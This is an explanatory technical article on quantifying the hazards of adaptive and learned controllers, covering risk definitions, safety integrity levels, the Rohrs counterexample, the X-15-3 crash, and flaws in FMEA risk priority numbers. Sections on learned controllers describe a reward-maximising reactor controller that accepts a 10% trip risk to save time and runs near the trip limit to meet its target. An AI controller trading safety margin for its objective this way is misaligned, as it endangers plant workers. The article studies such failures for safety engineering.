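# Putting numbers on the hazards of AI-driven adaptive control systems

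## Hazard levels and adaptive controllers: the basic notions

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine, vehicle or industrial plant and adjusts it to keep it running as its operators want. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots are examples. For most of control engineering's history, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into adjustments. An adaptive or learning controller derives some or all of that rule from data. Engineers may train a neural network on records of past operation, or let a program search for a good rule by trial and error in a simulator. Some of these systems keep changing after they enter service.

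Safety engineers quantify the ways a plant can hurt people. Companies and regulators use those numbers to decide whether a plant needs another shutdown system, how often staff must test that system, and whether the plant may run at all. Engineers developed these methods for valves, relays and programs whose behaviour was fully specified. How far the methods apply to a controller whose behaviour nobody specified is a hard question, and even stating it requires a few terms that engineers use loosely.

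### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as pressure, heat, speed or a toxic substance. It causes harm only when a hazardous event occurs. In Lundteigen's (2026) washing machine example from *Functional Safety*, the rotating drum and the water are the hazards, the door opening mid-cycle is the hazardous event, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

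Analysts use "hazardous event" inconsistently, and some apply it to any point between the first loss of control and the accident. *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as an event that can cause harm, and reserves "hazardous situation" for cases where a person is within reach of the hazard. A robot arm swinging wildly through an empty cell is a hazardous event, and if a technician is in the cell, it is also a hazardous situation. Exposure, the probability that somebody is in the danger zone when the event occurs, links the two. Two other probabilities can lower the number of injuries: that people get out of the way in time, and that those the hazard reaches escape the harm in question.

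Severity is how bad the harm is. IEC sorts it into ascending classes, starting with S1 (scratches and bruises that need first aid) and S2 (reversible injuries that need a doctor), and notes that practitioners generally avoid giving severity a number and a unit. They usually specify the severity in words, such as "one death", and then ask how often harm of that kind would occur.

Risk puts these pieces together. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

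R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, N

Removing the probabilities from a description of risk leaves the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*.

Many engineers use a shorter formula for risk, the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, which also appears in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. An accident that kills one person every hundred years and an accident that kills a hundred people every ten thousand years both average 0.01 deaths a year, yet few communities would treat them alike. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average is not enough for decision-makers who give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The objection is much weaker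 when an analysis deals with a single severity, since then only the frequency varies.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and can in principle be measured. A probability is a degree of confidence, which people need most when trials are few. Paté-Cornell draws a related distinction using a die. If the die is known to be fair, the chance of a six is known and only the next throw is uncertain (aleatory uncertainty). If nobody knows whether the die is fair, the chance itself is uncertain (epistemic uncertainty). A pump model with decades of service records is like the fair die, while a newly trained controller is like the unchecked one, so an early estimate of the controller's failure rate will largely reflect how confident its assessors are.

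Kaplan and Garrick also addressed a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They added a row to the list for everything nobody has thought of, and asked what evidence bears on its probability. That probability may be small for a plant built of familiar parts, but there is less reason to assume so when no person wrote the rule that controls the plant.

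### Score, required class, estimated frequency

A hazard level is a number or class that an analyst gives to a possible failure to express how severe and how likely its harm is. The term can refer to an ordinal score, a required integrity class or an estimated frequency, and converting one into another requires further assumptions.

An ordinal score only ranks events. Lundteigen gives a typical pair of scales from 1 to 5. Severity 5 is the loss of several lives and of a whole facility, 4 is severe injury or one death, and 1 is minor injury with little or no downtime. On the frequency scale, 5 means once to several times a year, 4 means typically less than once in ten years, and 3 means that people can imagine the event but have not yet seen it. An event that happens every three years falls between levels 4 and 5, so it has no score. This hardly matters in a workshop where the aim is to separate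 serious events from trivial ones, usually by placing each event on a grid whose cells the company has already marked as acceptable, conditionally acceptable or unacceptable. It matters much more when someone does arithmetic with the scores, as some methods require. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, describes one for machinery in which the analyst adds separate ratings for frequency, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance.

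An estimated frequency has a unit, such as events per year. An analyst can multiply it by the probability that a protective device fails, add it to the frequencies of other causes, and compare it with a limit. Experience can also prove it wrong, which is hardly true of a score of 3. The IEC calls the maximum rate that people accept for harm of a stated severity a "tolerable risk limit". According to Lundteigen, offshore oil and gas companies often accept the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the main support structure, at most once in 10,000 years, and typically limit each single event that could lead to such a loss to a tenth of that rate.

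A required integrity class is assigned to a safety function, not to an accident. A safety function, such as closing the inlet valve when the pressure passes the limit, brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular hazard arises. To set the class, the analyst estimates how often the accident would happen without the function and divides by the tolerable frequency. The result determines how dependable the function has to be. If a tank would exceed its design pressure once in five years, and the company tolerates this once in 10,000 years, the function must cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000.

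### Safety integrity levels

The best-known classes of this sort are the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. Each of the four levels corresponds to a range of failure figures.

| SIL | Low-demand use: probability of failure on demand (PFD) | High-demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
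|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. SIL 4 is the most demanding class.

The two columns exist because safety functions differ in how often they have to act. A low-demand function has to act less than once a year on average, like an emergency shutdown valve that stands open for years. Such a valve can seize without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. The probability that it is stuck rises between tests and drops when a test reveals the fault, and the PFD is the average over that cycle. For a single device whose faults only a test reveals, the PFD is about half the product of the failure rate and the test interval. A valve that seizes once in a hundred years on average and is tested yearly therefore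 has a PFD of roughly 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005.

That value lies in the SIL 2 band and means that the function may fail no more than once in 200 demands. Lundteigen estimates that, with one demand a year, the hazardous event would then occur about once every 200 years. The risk reduction factor is 1 ÷ PFD, which here is 200. The overpressured tank above needs a factor of 2,000, so if a single function provides all the risk reduction, it needs a PFD of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band.

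A high-demand function has to act once a year or more, and a continuous one works all the time as part of normal operation, like a machine's speed limiter. In both cases a dangerous failure leads to an accident soon or at once, so the useful measure is how often the function fails, rather than how likely it is to be out of order at a given moment. This measure is the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the weakest figure in the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁵ per hour, is about one dangerous failure in eleven years, and the strictest in SIL 4, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is about one in 114,000 years. Because a year is close to 10⁴ hours, a low-demand function that faces exactly one demand a year allows about as many dangerous events as the PFH figure in the same row.

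Other industries have their own scales. Machine builders who follow ISO 13849 use performance levels from a to e, which Lundteigen matches to PFH bands from 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ at level a down to 10⁻⁸–10⁻⁷ at level e. Car makers who follow ISO 26262 assign automotive safety integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest, according to the severity of the harm, the exposure to the driving situation and the chance that the people involved can control it. In civil aviation, developers assign software and equipment an assurance level from E up to A according to how severely a failure would affect the aircraft, with A for failures that could be catastrophic.

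All these classes state requirements. A SIL 3 requirement specifies how good a function must be but is no evidence of how good it is. Raising a requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 therefore makes nothing safer until somebody builds a better function and produces the evidence for it. The machinery standard uses PLr for the performance level required and PLa for the level achieved, and the builder has to show that the achieved level is at least the required one. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of IEC 61508 that would replace the 2010 edition, also distinguishes more sharply between the SIL required and the capability achieved.

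A SIL applies to one particular safety function, not to a whole system, so "the SIL of the AI" has no meaning until someone names the function. Besides a stricter numerical target, a higher SIL brings stricter rules for hardware architecture, programming tools and procedures because, as Lundteigen points out, PFD and PFH leave out some types of failure, chiefly those caused by faults in specification or software rather than by wear. For a single safety system, the draft allows no target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which IEC regards as the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

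### Control loops and how they adapt

Most controllers work in a loop. A sensor measures some quantity, the controller compares it with the desired value, an actuator such as a valve or motor changes the plant, and the sensor measures the result. In the simplest kind of loop for cooling a vessel, the coolant flow *u* depends on how far the temperature *T* lies above its target:

*u* = *u*₀ + *K* (*T* − *T*target)

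Here *u*₀ is the baseline coolant flow, and *K*, the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts. If the gain is too small, the vessel overheats before the coolant flow increases enough, and if it is too large, the temperature swings back and forth. *K* and *u*₀ are the controller's parameters, and an engineer normally sets them once.

Classical adaptive control, which long predates modern machine learning, adds a second rule that changes the control rule's parameters. Suppose deposits build up on the cooling surface over several months, so the same flow removes less heat. A classical adaptive controller estimates from recent measurements how strongly the temperature responds to the coolant, and raises *K* to compensate. Engineers write down both rules, there are few parameters, and under stated assumptions about the plant they can often prove that the loop stays stable. However, they cannot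 tell from the drawings what value *K* will have on a given day, because it depends on the data.

A learned controller replaces the formula with a function fitted to data, *u* = *f*(*z*; θ), where *z* is the set of current measurements and θ is the set of parameters, often thousands or millions of neural-network weights that no engineer chose individually. In a frozen controller, θ stays the same after training, so the same measurements always produce the same action unless the designers have added randomness. In this respect, a frozen network is easier to analyze for safety than a classical adaptive controller, because the controller in service is the same one that engineers tested. The plant it controls may still change.

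In periodic retraining, engineers collect new data at intervals, train the controller again and install the result. The plant then runs on a sequence of frozen controllers, with parameters θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on, and the staff can test each version before they release it. In online learning, the program changes θ during operation, after every batch or even every measurement. Nobody can test next month's controller in advance, because its parameters do not exist yet.

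A controller can be learned, adaptive, or both. A neural network with frozen weights is learned but not adaptive. A classical controller that tunes its own gain is adaptive, even though engineers wrote its rules. Retraining and online learning produce controllers that are both.

### A reactor with a learned controller

Suppose that a chemical plant has a batch reactor, a closed vessel that workers fill with ingredients, run until the reaction is complete, then empty and fill again. The reaction gives off heat. A coolant flows through a jacket around the vessel and carries the heat away. In simplified form the temperature *T* obeys

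*C* d*T*/d*t* = *Q*(*T*) − *h* (*T* − *T*coolant)

where *C* is the heat capacity of the vessel and its contents, *Q* the heat that the reaction releases each second, and *h* a measure of how well the jacket removes heat. The danger lies in the shapes of the two terms on the right. *Q* rises steeply, almost exponentially, as the mixture warms, while for a given coolant flow the heat removed rises only in proportion to the temperature difference. Past a certain point the coolant can no longer keep up: a hotter mixture reacts faster, which makes it hotter still. Chemists call this thermal runaway, and it can burst the vessel.

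A learned controller sets the reactor's coolant flow. It reads the temperature, how fast the temperature is changing, and the time since the batch began. Its developers trained it to finish batches quickly without overheating them. Faster batches are the reason to use such a controller, but aiming for speed also pushes the reaction towards higher temperatures. The controller could be a network frozen before delivery, one that engineers retrain every few months, or one that learns from each batch.

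A safety trip, separate from the controller, shuts the reaction down automatically when the temperature crosses a fixed limit, for instance by injecting a chemical. The trip has its own temperature sensor, logic and valve, and it does not learn.

In the terms defined above, the reacting mixture is the hazard, and too little coolant at the wrong moment is the initiating event. The trip is the safety function, and a temperature that reaches the trip limit is a demand on it. If the trip fails, the runaway reaction bursts the vessel, which is the hazardous event. The severity considered is the death of a person nearby.

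The company tolerates at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal accident at this reactor. Someone is within lethal range of the vessel 10% of the time, and for simplicity we assume that anyone within that range dies if it bursts. These figures are invented for illustration, but the limit is of the same order of magnitude as the offshore criteria.

Two of the assumptions are questionable. The 10% is a fair measure of exposure only if people's movements are unrelated to the state of the reactor, but operators tend to walk over to equipment that is behaving oddly. The trip counts as a low-demand function, with a PFD as the right measure, only if the temperature reaches the limit less than once a year on average, and that frequency depends on the learned controller.

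## How adaptive and learning controllers fail

### What counts as a failure

A relief valve that opens at 14 bar when its data sheet specifies 10 has clearly failed, but no data sheet lists the right action for a learned controller in every situation. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training data specify a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the right response changes smoothly, so that halfway between two training cases it is roughly halfway between their right responses. In the batch reactor, this assumption is fair at moderate temperatures but poor near runaway, where the coolant needed rises much faster than the temperature.

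Controller failure is better defined by what happens to the plant than by what the program does. In the sense that matters for safety, a controller fails when its action or inaction takes the plant past a safe limit and another available action would have kept the plant within it. This excludes cases that no controller could have prevented, such as when a coolant pump suddenly stops. The definition does not depend on whether the controller computed its action correctly, though that greatly affects how to repair it.

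If the reactor's temperature sensor sticks at 70 °C while the mixture is at 90 °C, a part has broken, and a new sensor fixes the problem. If a programmer reversed the scale of the coolant valve, so that a command for 70% flow gives 30%, the controller has a design fault. Every copy has the same fault, and the fix is to make the program do what its designers intended. A third kind of failure occurs if a supplier changes an ingredient and the new mixture reacts faster than any in the training data. The sensor reads correctly, the network computes what it learned, and the valve moves as commanded, but the coolant still comes too late. Engineers who check the parts and the code will find nothing to repair, because the learned rule is inadequate for the new mixture.

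Both the reversed scale and the inadequate rule cause systematic failures, which happen every time their triggering conditions occur. An identical backup controller would fail in the same way at the same time.

In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) argue that existing hazard analyses for adaptive systems focus too narrowly on component failures, such as stuck valves and short circuits, and so miss accidents in which every component works as designed. These analyses also tend to cover the part of the system that does the work but not the part that adapts it. In one of the paper's examples, the adapting part of a self-driving vehicle resets the brake controller incorrectly, and the vehicle then brakes too weakly for the conditions.

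Adaptations can be sorted into four types. A Type 0 adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function. In Type I, the system chooses from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions, as when a reactor controller picks one of three approved gains. In Type II, the options are also fixed, but some are safe only in certain conditions, so the system has to check that those conditions hold before it switches. Type III covers every adaptation whose safety could not be established at design time, such as those of a reactor controller that learns online.

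### Drift, bursting and missing dynamics

Classical adaptive controllers have far fewer parameters than neural networks, and control theorists have worked out in detail how these controllers fail. One cause of failure is data that contain too little information.

Suppose the reactor's adaptive controller assumes that the heat removed is *a* × *u* + *b*, where *u* is the coolant flow, and estimates *a* and *b* from measurements. During a long quiet spell, the flow stays at 10 units and the jacket removes 15 kilowatts. The values *a* = 1 and *b* = 5 fit this perfectly, but so do *a* = 2 and *b* = −5, and any other pair where 10*a* + *b* = 15. Measurement noise can therefore push the estimates far along this line without producing any visible error, a failure called parameter drift. If the true value of *a* is 1 and the estimate has drifted to 2, the wrong estimate has no effect until the reaction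 gives off an extra 5 kilowatts. The controller then adds 2.5 units of coolant when the reactor needs 5.

Drift can also correct itself temporarily. The parameters wander until the loop becomes unstable and the temperature starts to swing. The swings provide enough information for the estimates to return to sensible values, so the loop settles and the drift starts again. Control engineers call these episodes bursting. To an operator, they look like random faults separated by long periods of normal operation, but no part has broken and the drift builds up throughout each quiet period.

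The other classical cause is behaviour that the designer's model leaves out. A model of the reactor may treat the valve as instantaneous when it takes a second to move. This hardly matters for slow changes, but for a fast enough oscillation the delays around the loop add up to half a cycle, and a correction meant to oppose the temperature swing reinforces it instead. The swing then grows if the loop amplifies it on each pass and dies away if the loop weakens it. An engineer who sets a fixed gain keeps it well below the level at which the swing would grow. An adaptation rule can raise the gain past that level unless its designer built in a limit.

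### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, attacked an assumption that the proofs had in common, namely that the designer knows how many poles and zeros the plant has, which roughly means how many separate delays and responses shape its behaviour. Their test plant was

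*y* = [2 / (*s* + 1)] × [229 / (*s*² + 30*s* + 229)] × *u*

where *u* is the control input, *y* the output, and *s* stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is a sluggish response that takes about a second, and the designer knows about it. The second is a response some fifteen times faster. It has no effect on the steady output, and the designer's model omits it.

The controller tries to make the plant behave like a reference model, 3 / (*s* + 3), which follows commands about three times as fast as the bare plant. It computes *u* = *k*₁*r* + *k*₂*y*, where *r* is the command. If the designer's model were complete, *k*₁ = 1.5 and *k*₂ = −1 would match the reference exactly. The controller has to find its own values, and changes them according to the error *e*, the reference output minus the measured output:

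d*k*₁/d*t* = *r* × *e*  and  d*k*₂/d*t* = *y* × *e*

Rohrs and his co-authors started the gains at 1.14 and −0.65, which are safe even with the fast response included. The loop would stay stable with *k*₂ fixed at any value down to about −17.

They then fed in a command containing an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles a second), where the complete plant lags by exactly half a cycle, or 180 degrees. The reference model has no such lag, so the error oscillated too. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by signals that oscillate at the same frequency, and the product of two such oscillations generally has a nonzero average, so the gains grew steadily. The oscillation in the output grew with them until the loop began to amplify and the system became unstable. At that moment the gains were still well inside the range that would have been stable had they stayed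 fixed. With a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second, where the lag is only 133 degrees, the system settled.

A second set of runs needed no unusual command. Take a command of zero and a constant error *d* in the measured output. The reference output is zero, so the error *e* is just the measured output with its sign reversed, and the rule for *k*₂ becomes

d*k*₂/d*t* = −(measured output)²

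A square is never negative, so *k*₂ can only go down. In the simulation, the output appeared to settle for a long time while *k*₂ moved slowly towards the edge, which it finally crossed. The controller would have passed a test that stopped during the quiet period.

Rohrs and colleagues give the size of the disturbance in this run as three millionths, but that figure is doubtful. With a disturbance that small and the adaptation rate they state, *k*₂ would need more than 50,000 years to reach −17, so the printed figures cannot all be right. The direction of the drift does not depend on the disturbance's amplitude, and its speed is roughly proportional to the square of that amplitude.

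Rohrs and his colleagues concluded that engineers could not use any of the adaptive algorithms they studied with confidence, since every real plant has fast behaviour that its model omits and disturbances that nobody can remove, such as mains hum. Designers have since found partial remedies. They stop the adaptation when the error is small, keep the gains within a preset range, or pull them gently back towards a default value. The proofs that Rohrs criticised were correct, but they covered only a class of plants to which no real plant belongs, which is why the example matters to anyone who wants a failure figure.

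### The crash of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces were very effective in the dense lower air and had almost no effect at high altitude, so no single gain suited the whole flight. The third aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The high gain made the aircraft follow the desired response closely, whatever the air density, and engineers did not need precise aerodynamic data in advance.

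On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams dropped from a B-52 in X-15-3 at 45,000 feet. A minute later, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system, and warning lights came on. The aircraft began to drift off its heading. By the peak of the flight, at 266,000 feet, it was pointing 15 degrees to the right, and soon afterwards it was descending with its nose at right angles to its path. The control room had no heading display, and the flight controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape". At 230,000 feet, while travelling at five times the speed of sound, the aircraft entered a spin.

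The X-15 came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving steeply. NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, says he now had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Then the MH-96 adaptive controller went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which kept the gain changer from reducing the pitch response as the air thickened. The control surfaces swung from stop to stop at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

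The accident board blamed the loss of heading on distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, and the break-up on the adaptive system, the MH-96. The board's two major recommendations were a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, neither of which concerned the MH-96.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, assigned blame differently. They found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or his experimental manoeuvres, and traced the start of the accident to the experiment, which nobody had been required to test for its effects on the aircraft. They thought the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off at the first clear signs of malfunction. They agreed with the board about the end of the flight. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate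 at or near its maximum gain, and the loads from that oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had turned the system off when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to.

Adaptation turned a spin that Adams had survived into a break-up, but it did not start the accident, and an aircraft with fixed gains might have spun too. In the terms used for the reactor, the flight combined faulty equipment with a design fault in the gain changer. A hazard analysis that listed the two separately would not have shown how one led to the other.

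Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and used theory developed in the decades since to design a replacement controller with a proof of correctness. Such a proof is an advance over a rule that searches for the edge of instability in flight, but it requires assumptions about the aircraft, and Rohrs had shown how much can depend on them.

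The system's earlier record gave little warning. The 1971 report credits the MH-96 with high reliability over 65 flights, the last of which was Adams's. "Reliability" there means that of electronic components, and pilots generally did not notice when one failed, because duplicate channels, automatic monitors and the adaptive gain made up for the loss. This compensation helps the flight in progress, but it also means a fault can use up the safety margin unnoticed. The reactor has the same problem if its controller compensates for deposits on the cooling surface. Temperatures look normal for months, until the valve is fully open and the controller cannot add more cooling.

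The same report lists gain above the critical value among the system's disadvantages. Play in the mechanism and electrical saturation could then cause growing aircraft motions. The gain also dropped at bad moments, because the pilot's commands and stray signals could resemble the oscillation the system was monitoring.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace flight accident fatal to the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One event is very little evidence for estimating a failure rate. At about 12 minutes per flight, the MH-96 spent some 13 hours in free flight, and one crash in 13 hours is not a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for adaptive control in general.

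### How learned controllers fail

A frozen neural network cannot drift the way Rohrs described, but it can still be unstable. The National Academies warn that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, can find controllers that are highly effective on complicated plants but then behave unstably and cause crashes. Most of the other problems come from differences between training and use.

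That gap is called distribution shift, and the National Academies give three causes. First, the training data may miss part of the controller's operating range, as when engineers collect reactor data only in winter, when the cooling water is cold. Second, the data may come from a simulator that differs from the plant, which is hard to avoid because no company will provoke real runaways for data. Third, the mix of situations may change. Training tends to lower average error by allowing poor performance on rare cases, which does little harm only while those cases stay rare.

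The mix of products can greatly affect how often a controller fails. Suppose a learned controller overheats one in 10,000 ordinary batches but one in 100 batches of a special recipe, which makes up 1% of production. Overall, it overheats about 2 batches in 10,000. If a large order raises the special recipe to half of production, the failure rate rises about twenty-five-fold, to about 50 in 10,000, even though neither the controller nor the chemistry has changed.

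A monitor that recognises unfamiliar situations would help, but it can miss some of them. A network learns to represent only the input features that its training task required. If the level of an impurity in the feedstock never varied during training, the task did not require the network to represent it, so a monitor built on that network may classify a batch with an unusual level of the impurity as familiar.

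Exploration is a hazard only for controllers that learn on the real plant, since mistakes in a simulator do no damage. Testing whether a reactor can run on less coolant means giving it less coolant, and each trial uses up some of the margin before runaway. The most informative trials tend to be near the limits, where the controller has the least data. Banning exploration also carries a risk, because a loop that never varies its actions produces the uninformative data that lead to parameter drift.

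Developers can also specify the wrong reward. Suppose the reactor's controller earns 100 points for each hour saved on a batch and loses 1,000 points if the temperature reaches the trip limit. If it maximises its average score, it will run up to a 10% risk of a trip to save one hour. Raising the penalty to a million points lowers the acceptable risk to 1 in 10,000, which matches what the developers want. But a training run of a few thousand batches may then include no trips, leaving the controller almost no chance to learn from the penalty.

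Periodic retraining can cause forgetting, because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and training on new data can overwrite what it learned earlier. A reactor controller retrained on three summer months may handle summer batches better but cold feedstock worse. Its average score on recent data will not reveal this loss, and neither will earlier test results, which were measured before the retraining.

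The controller's own actions also shape the data for the next round of training. A competent controller keeps the temperature away from the limit, so the plant's records fill up with uneventful batches and contain almost nothing about how to stop a runaway. Operators distort the records further. If the network calls for too little coolant and an operator opens the valve by hand, the temperature falls. If the log stores the network's command instead of the actual valve position, the next version will learn that too little coolant cools the reactor. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, notes that an AI algorithm inherits the imperfections of its input data.

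### Learned controllers in chemical plants

Learned controllers have already run real chemical processes. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning program from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa controlled a distillation process at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. It directly operated valves that experienced staff had previously adjusted by hand. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, formally adopted the program in 2023.

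A trial like this shows that a learned controller can do the job, but it provides much less evidence about rare failures. Thirty-five days is 840 hours, while the weakest SIL 1 figure for a function in continuous use is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A controller that failed a hundred times as often would still have a better than 40% chance of running for 840 hours without a dangerous failure.

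Even a long record without accidents can mislead, because operators and safety trips are there to catch a controller's mistakes. When a trip stops an overheating reactor, the company loses a batch but nobody is hurt, so the event doesn't appear in accident statistics. Counts of trip activations and manual takeovers are more informative, along with the hours of operation and the controller version in use at the time. An analyst could at least use these figures to estimate how often the controller places a demand on the trip.

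### A controller that meets its objective

Suppose the reactor's trip acts at 100 °C and the plant runs 500 batches a year. The controller has learned to let the temperature peak at 95 °C because batches finish fastest that way. Small differences in ingredients and cooling water make the actual peak vary from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The controller meets its production target.

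If the peaks follow a normal distribution, the chance of reaching 100 °C is about 0.6% per batch, or roughly three trips a year. If the controller had aimed for 90 °C, the same calculation would give one trip in about 7,000 years. That second figure is unrealistic, because a worker who loads the wrong ingredient will cause a trip long before then, but trips would still be much rarer than at 95 °C. At 95 °C the trip is no longer a low-demand function, so the PFD the company calculated for it is the wrong measure.

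By the definition at the start, the controller fails about three times a year, because more coolant would have kept those batches below the limit. It follows the same rule in the other 497 batches but avoids failure because their ingredients are ordinary. A company that waits for such failures will need months to notice that anything is wrong.

The company can fix this by choosing the safe limit more carefully. If it requires the controller to stay below 90 °C, ten degrees short of the trip temperature, about 497 of the 500 batches break the requirement, and the staff will very probably find out on the first day.

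## Scores that multiply severity, likelihood and detection

A company that is still designing its plant has no trips or manual takeovers to count. Its engineers usually start by listing what could go wrong and ranking the list to decide what to work on first. A common method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The analysts take one component at a time and write down how and why it can fail, how the failure would affect the component and the whole system, and how to prevent it. If they also rank the failures, the method is called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA).

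The ranking generally uses a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

Here *S* is the severity of the effects, *O* is how often the failure occurs, and *D* is how hard it is to detect. Analysts rate each factor from 1 to 10, so the RPN lies between 1 and 1,000. A detection rating of 1 means somebody will certainly notice the failure before it does damage, and 10 means nobody will.

### An accident on an AI-run packaging line

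Berezutskyi (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Safety*, applied the method to an accident at a food factory. An AI system ran the packaging line, identifying products by camera, checking the packaging and coordinating the robot arms. During scheduled maintenance, a worker stepped into an arm's operating zone without stopping the line. The system did not detect the worker, who suffered a hand injury.

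Berezutskyi rated this failure 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which gives an RPN of 270. He treated anything above roughly 100 as a high priority. The table shows his three results, how each changes if every rating moves by one point, and the failure he assigned the same number to in his conclusions.

| Failure in the results | *S* × *O* × *D* | RPN | All ratings one lower | All ratings one higher | Failure in the conclusions |
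|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not detect a worker | 9 × 6 × 5 | 270 | 160 | 420 | Uncontrolled algorithmic intervention in critical operations |
| AI has no link to the emergency systems | 8 × 4 × 6 | 192 | 105 | 315 | Erroneous product classification |
| AI modules lose communication | 7 × 5 × 4 | 140 | 72 | 240 | Loss of accuracy as the environment changes |

The first and last columns describe very different failures, a misclassified product and a missing emergency stop, yet both have an RPN of 192. The paper's abstract matches the results, so the mistake is probably in the conclusions.

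Berezutskyi based the ratings on typical values from international practice, adapted to the case, rather than on counts of failures. He described them as expert judgements for a preliminary ranking. His remedies are sensible, but anyone who had read the accident description could have suggested most of them without the numbers. They are more varied training data, lidar and thermal sensors, a physical emergency stop connected to the AI, and a safe shutdown when communication fails.

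He also simplified the system by excluding real-time self-learning and keeping the ranking weights fixed. The results therefore apply at most to a controller that does not learn while running, although he recommends the approach for adaptive AI systems.

Berezutskyi proposed a second index, PTSR, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity and by the time a worker is exposed to it. Including exposure time addresses a real gap, since a robot arm endangers someone who works beside it all day more than someone who walks past. If the probability were a rate per hour and the time a number of hours, their product would be the expected number of hazardous events during the exposure, which is measurable. However, Berezutskyi gives no units or numerical results, reporting only that the undetected worker "received a higher PTSR rating". He also defines the time factor inconsistently,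 first as the system's reaction time in the methods and later as the duration of exposure.

### Why the product does not measure risk

An error of one point in every rating is an extreme case, but much smaller errors can change the ranking. If the detection rating for the undetected worker were 4 instead of 5, and the occurrence rating for the missing emergency link were 5 instead of 4, their RPNs would be 216 and 240, and the two failures would change places. Real disagreements are often larger. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, a white paper on safety checks in proton therapy, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which experienced assessors' RPNs varied by a factor of ten.

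The threshold of 100 is also a problem because 501 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give a higher RPN, so a failure with ratings picked at random has about an even chance of becoming a high priority. The five typical AI failures in a table in Berezutskyi's paper all exceed the threshold.

Suppose the batch reactor's engineers rate a runaway caused by late cooling at 10 × 2 × 6, because it could kill someone but should be rare. They rate a batch spoiled by too much cooling at 3 × 8 × 5. Both score 120. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, point out that 24 different combinations of ratings produce that number. If the engineers then decide that the temperature alarm is slightly better than they thought, and lower the runaway's detection rating to 5, its RPN falls to 100. The potentially fatal runaway is then no longer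 above the threshold, although the spoiled batch still is.

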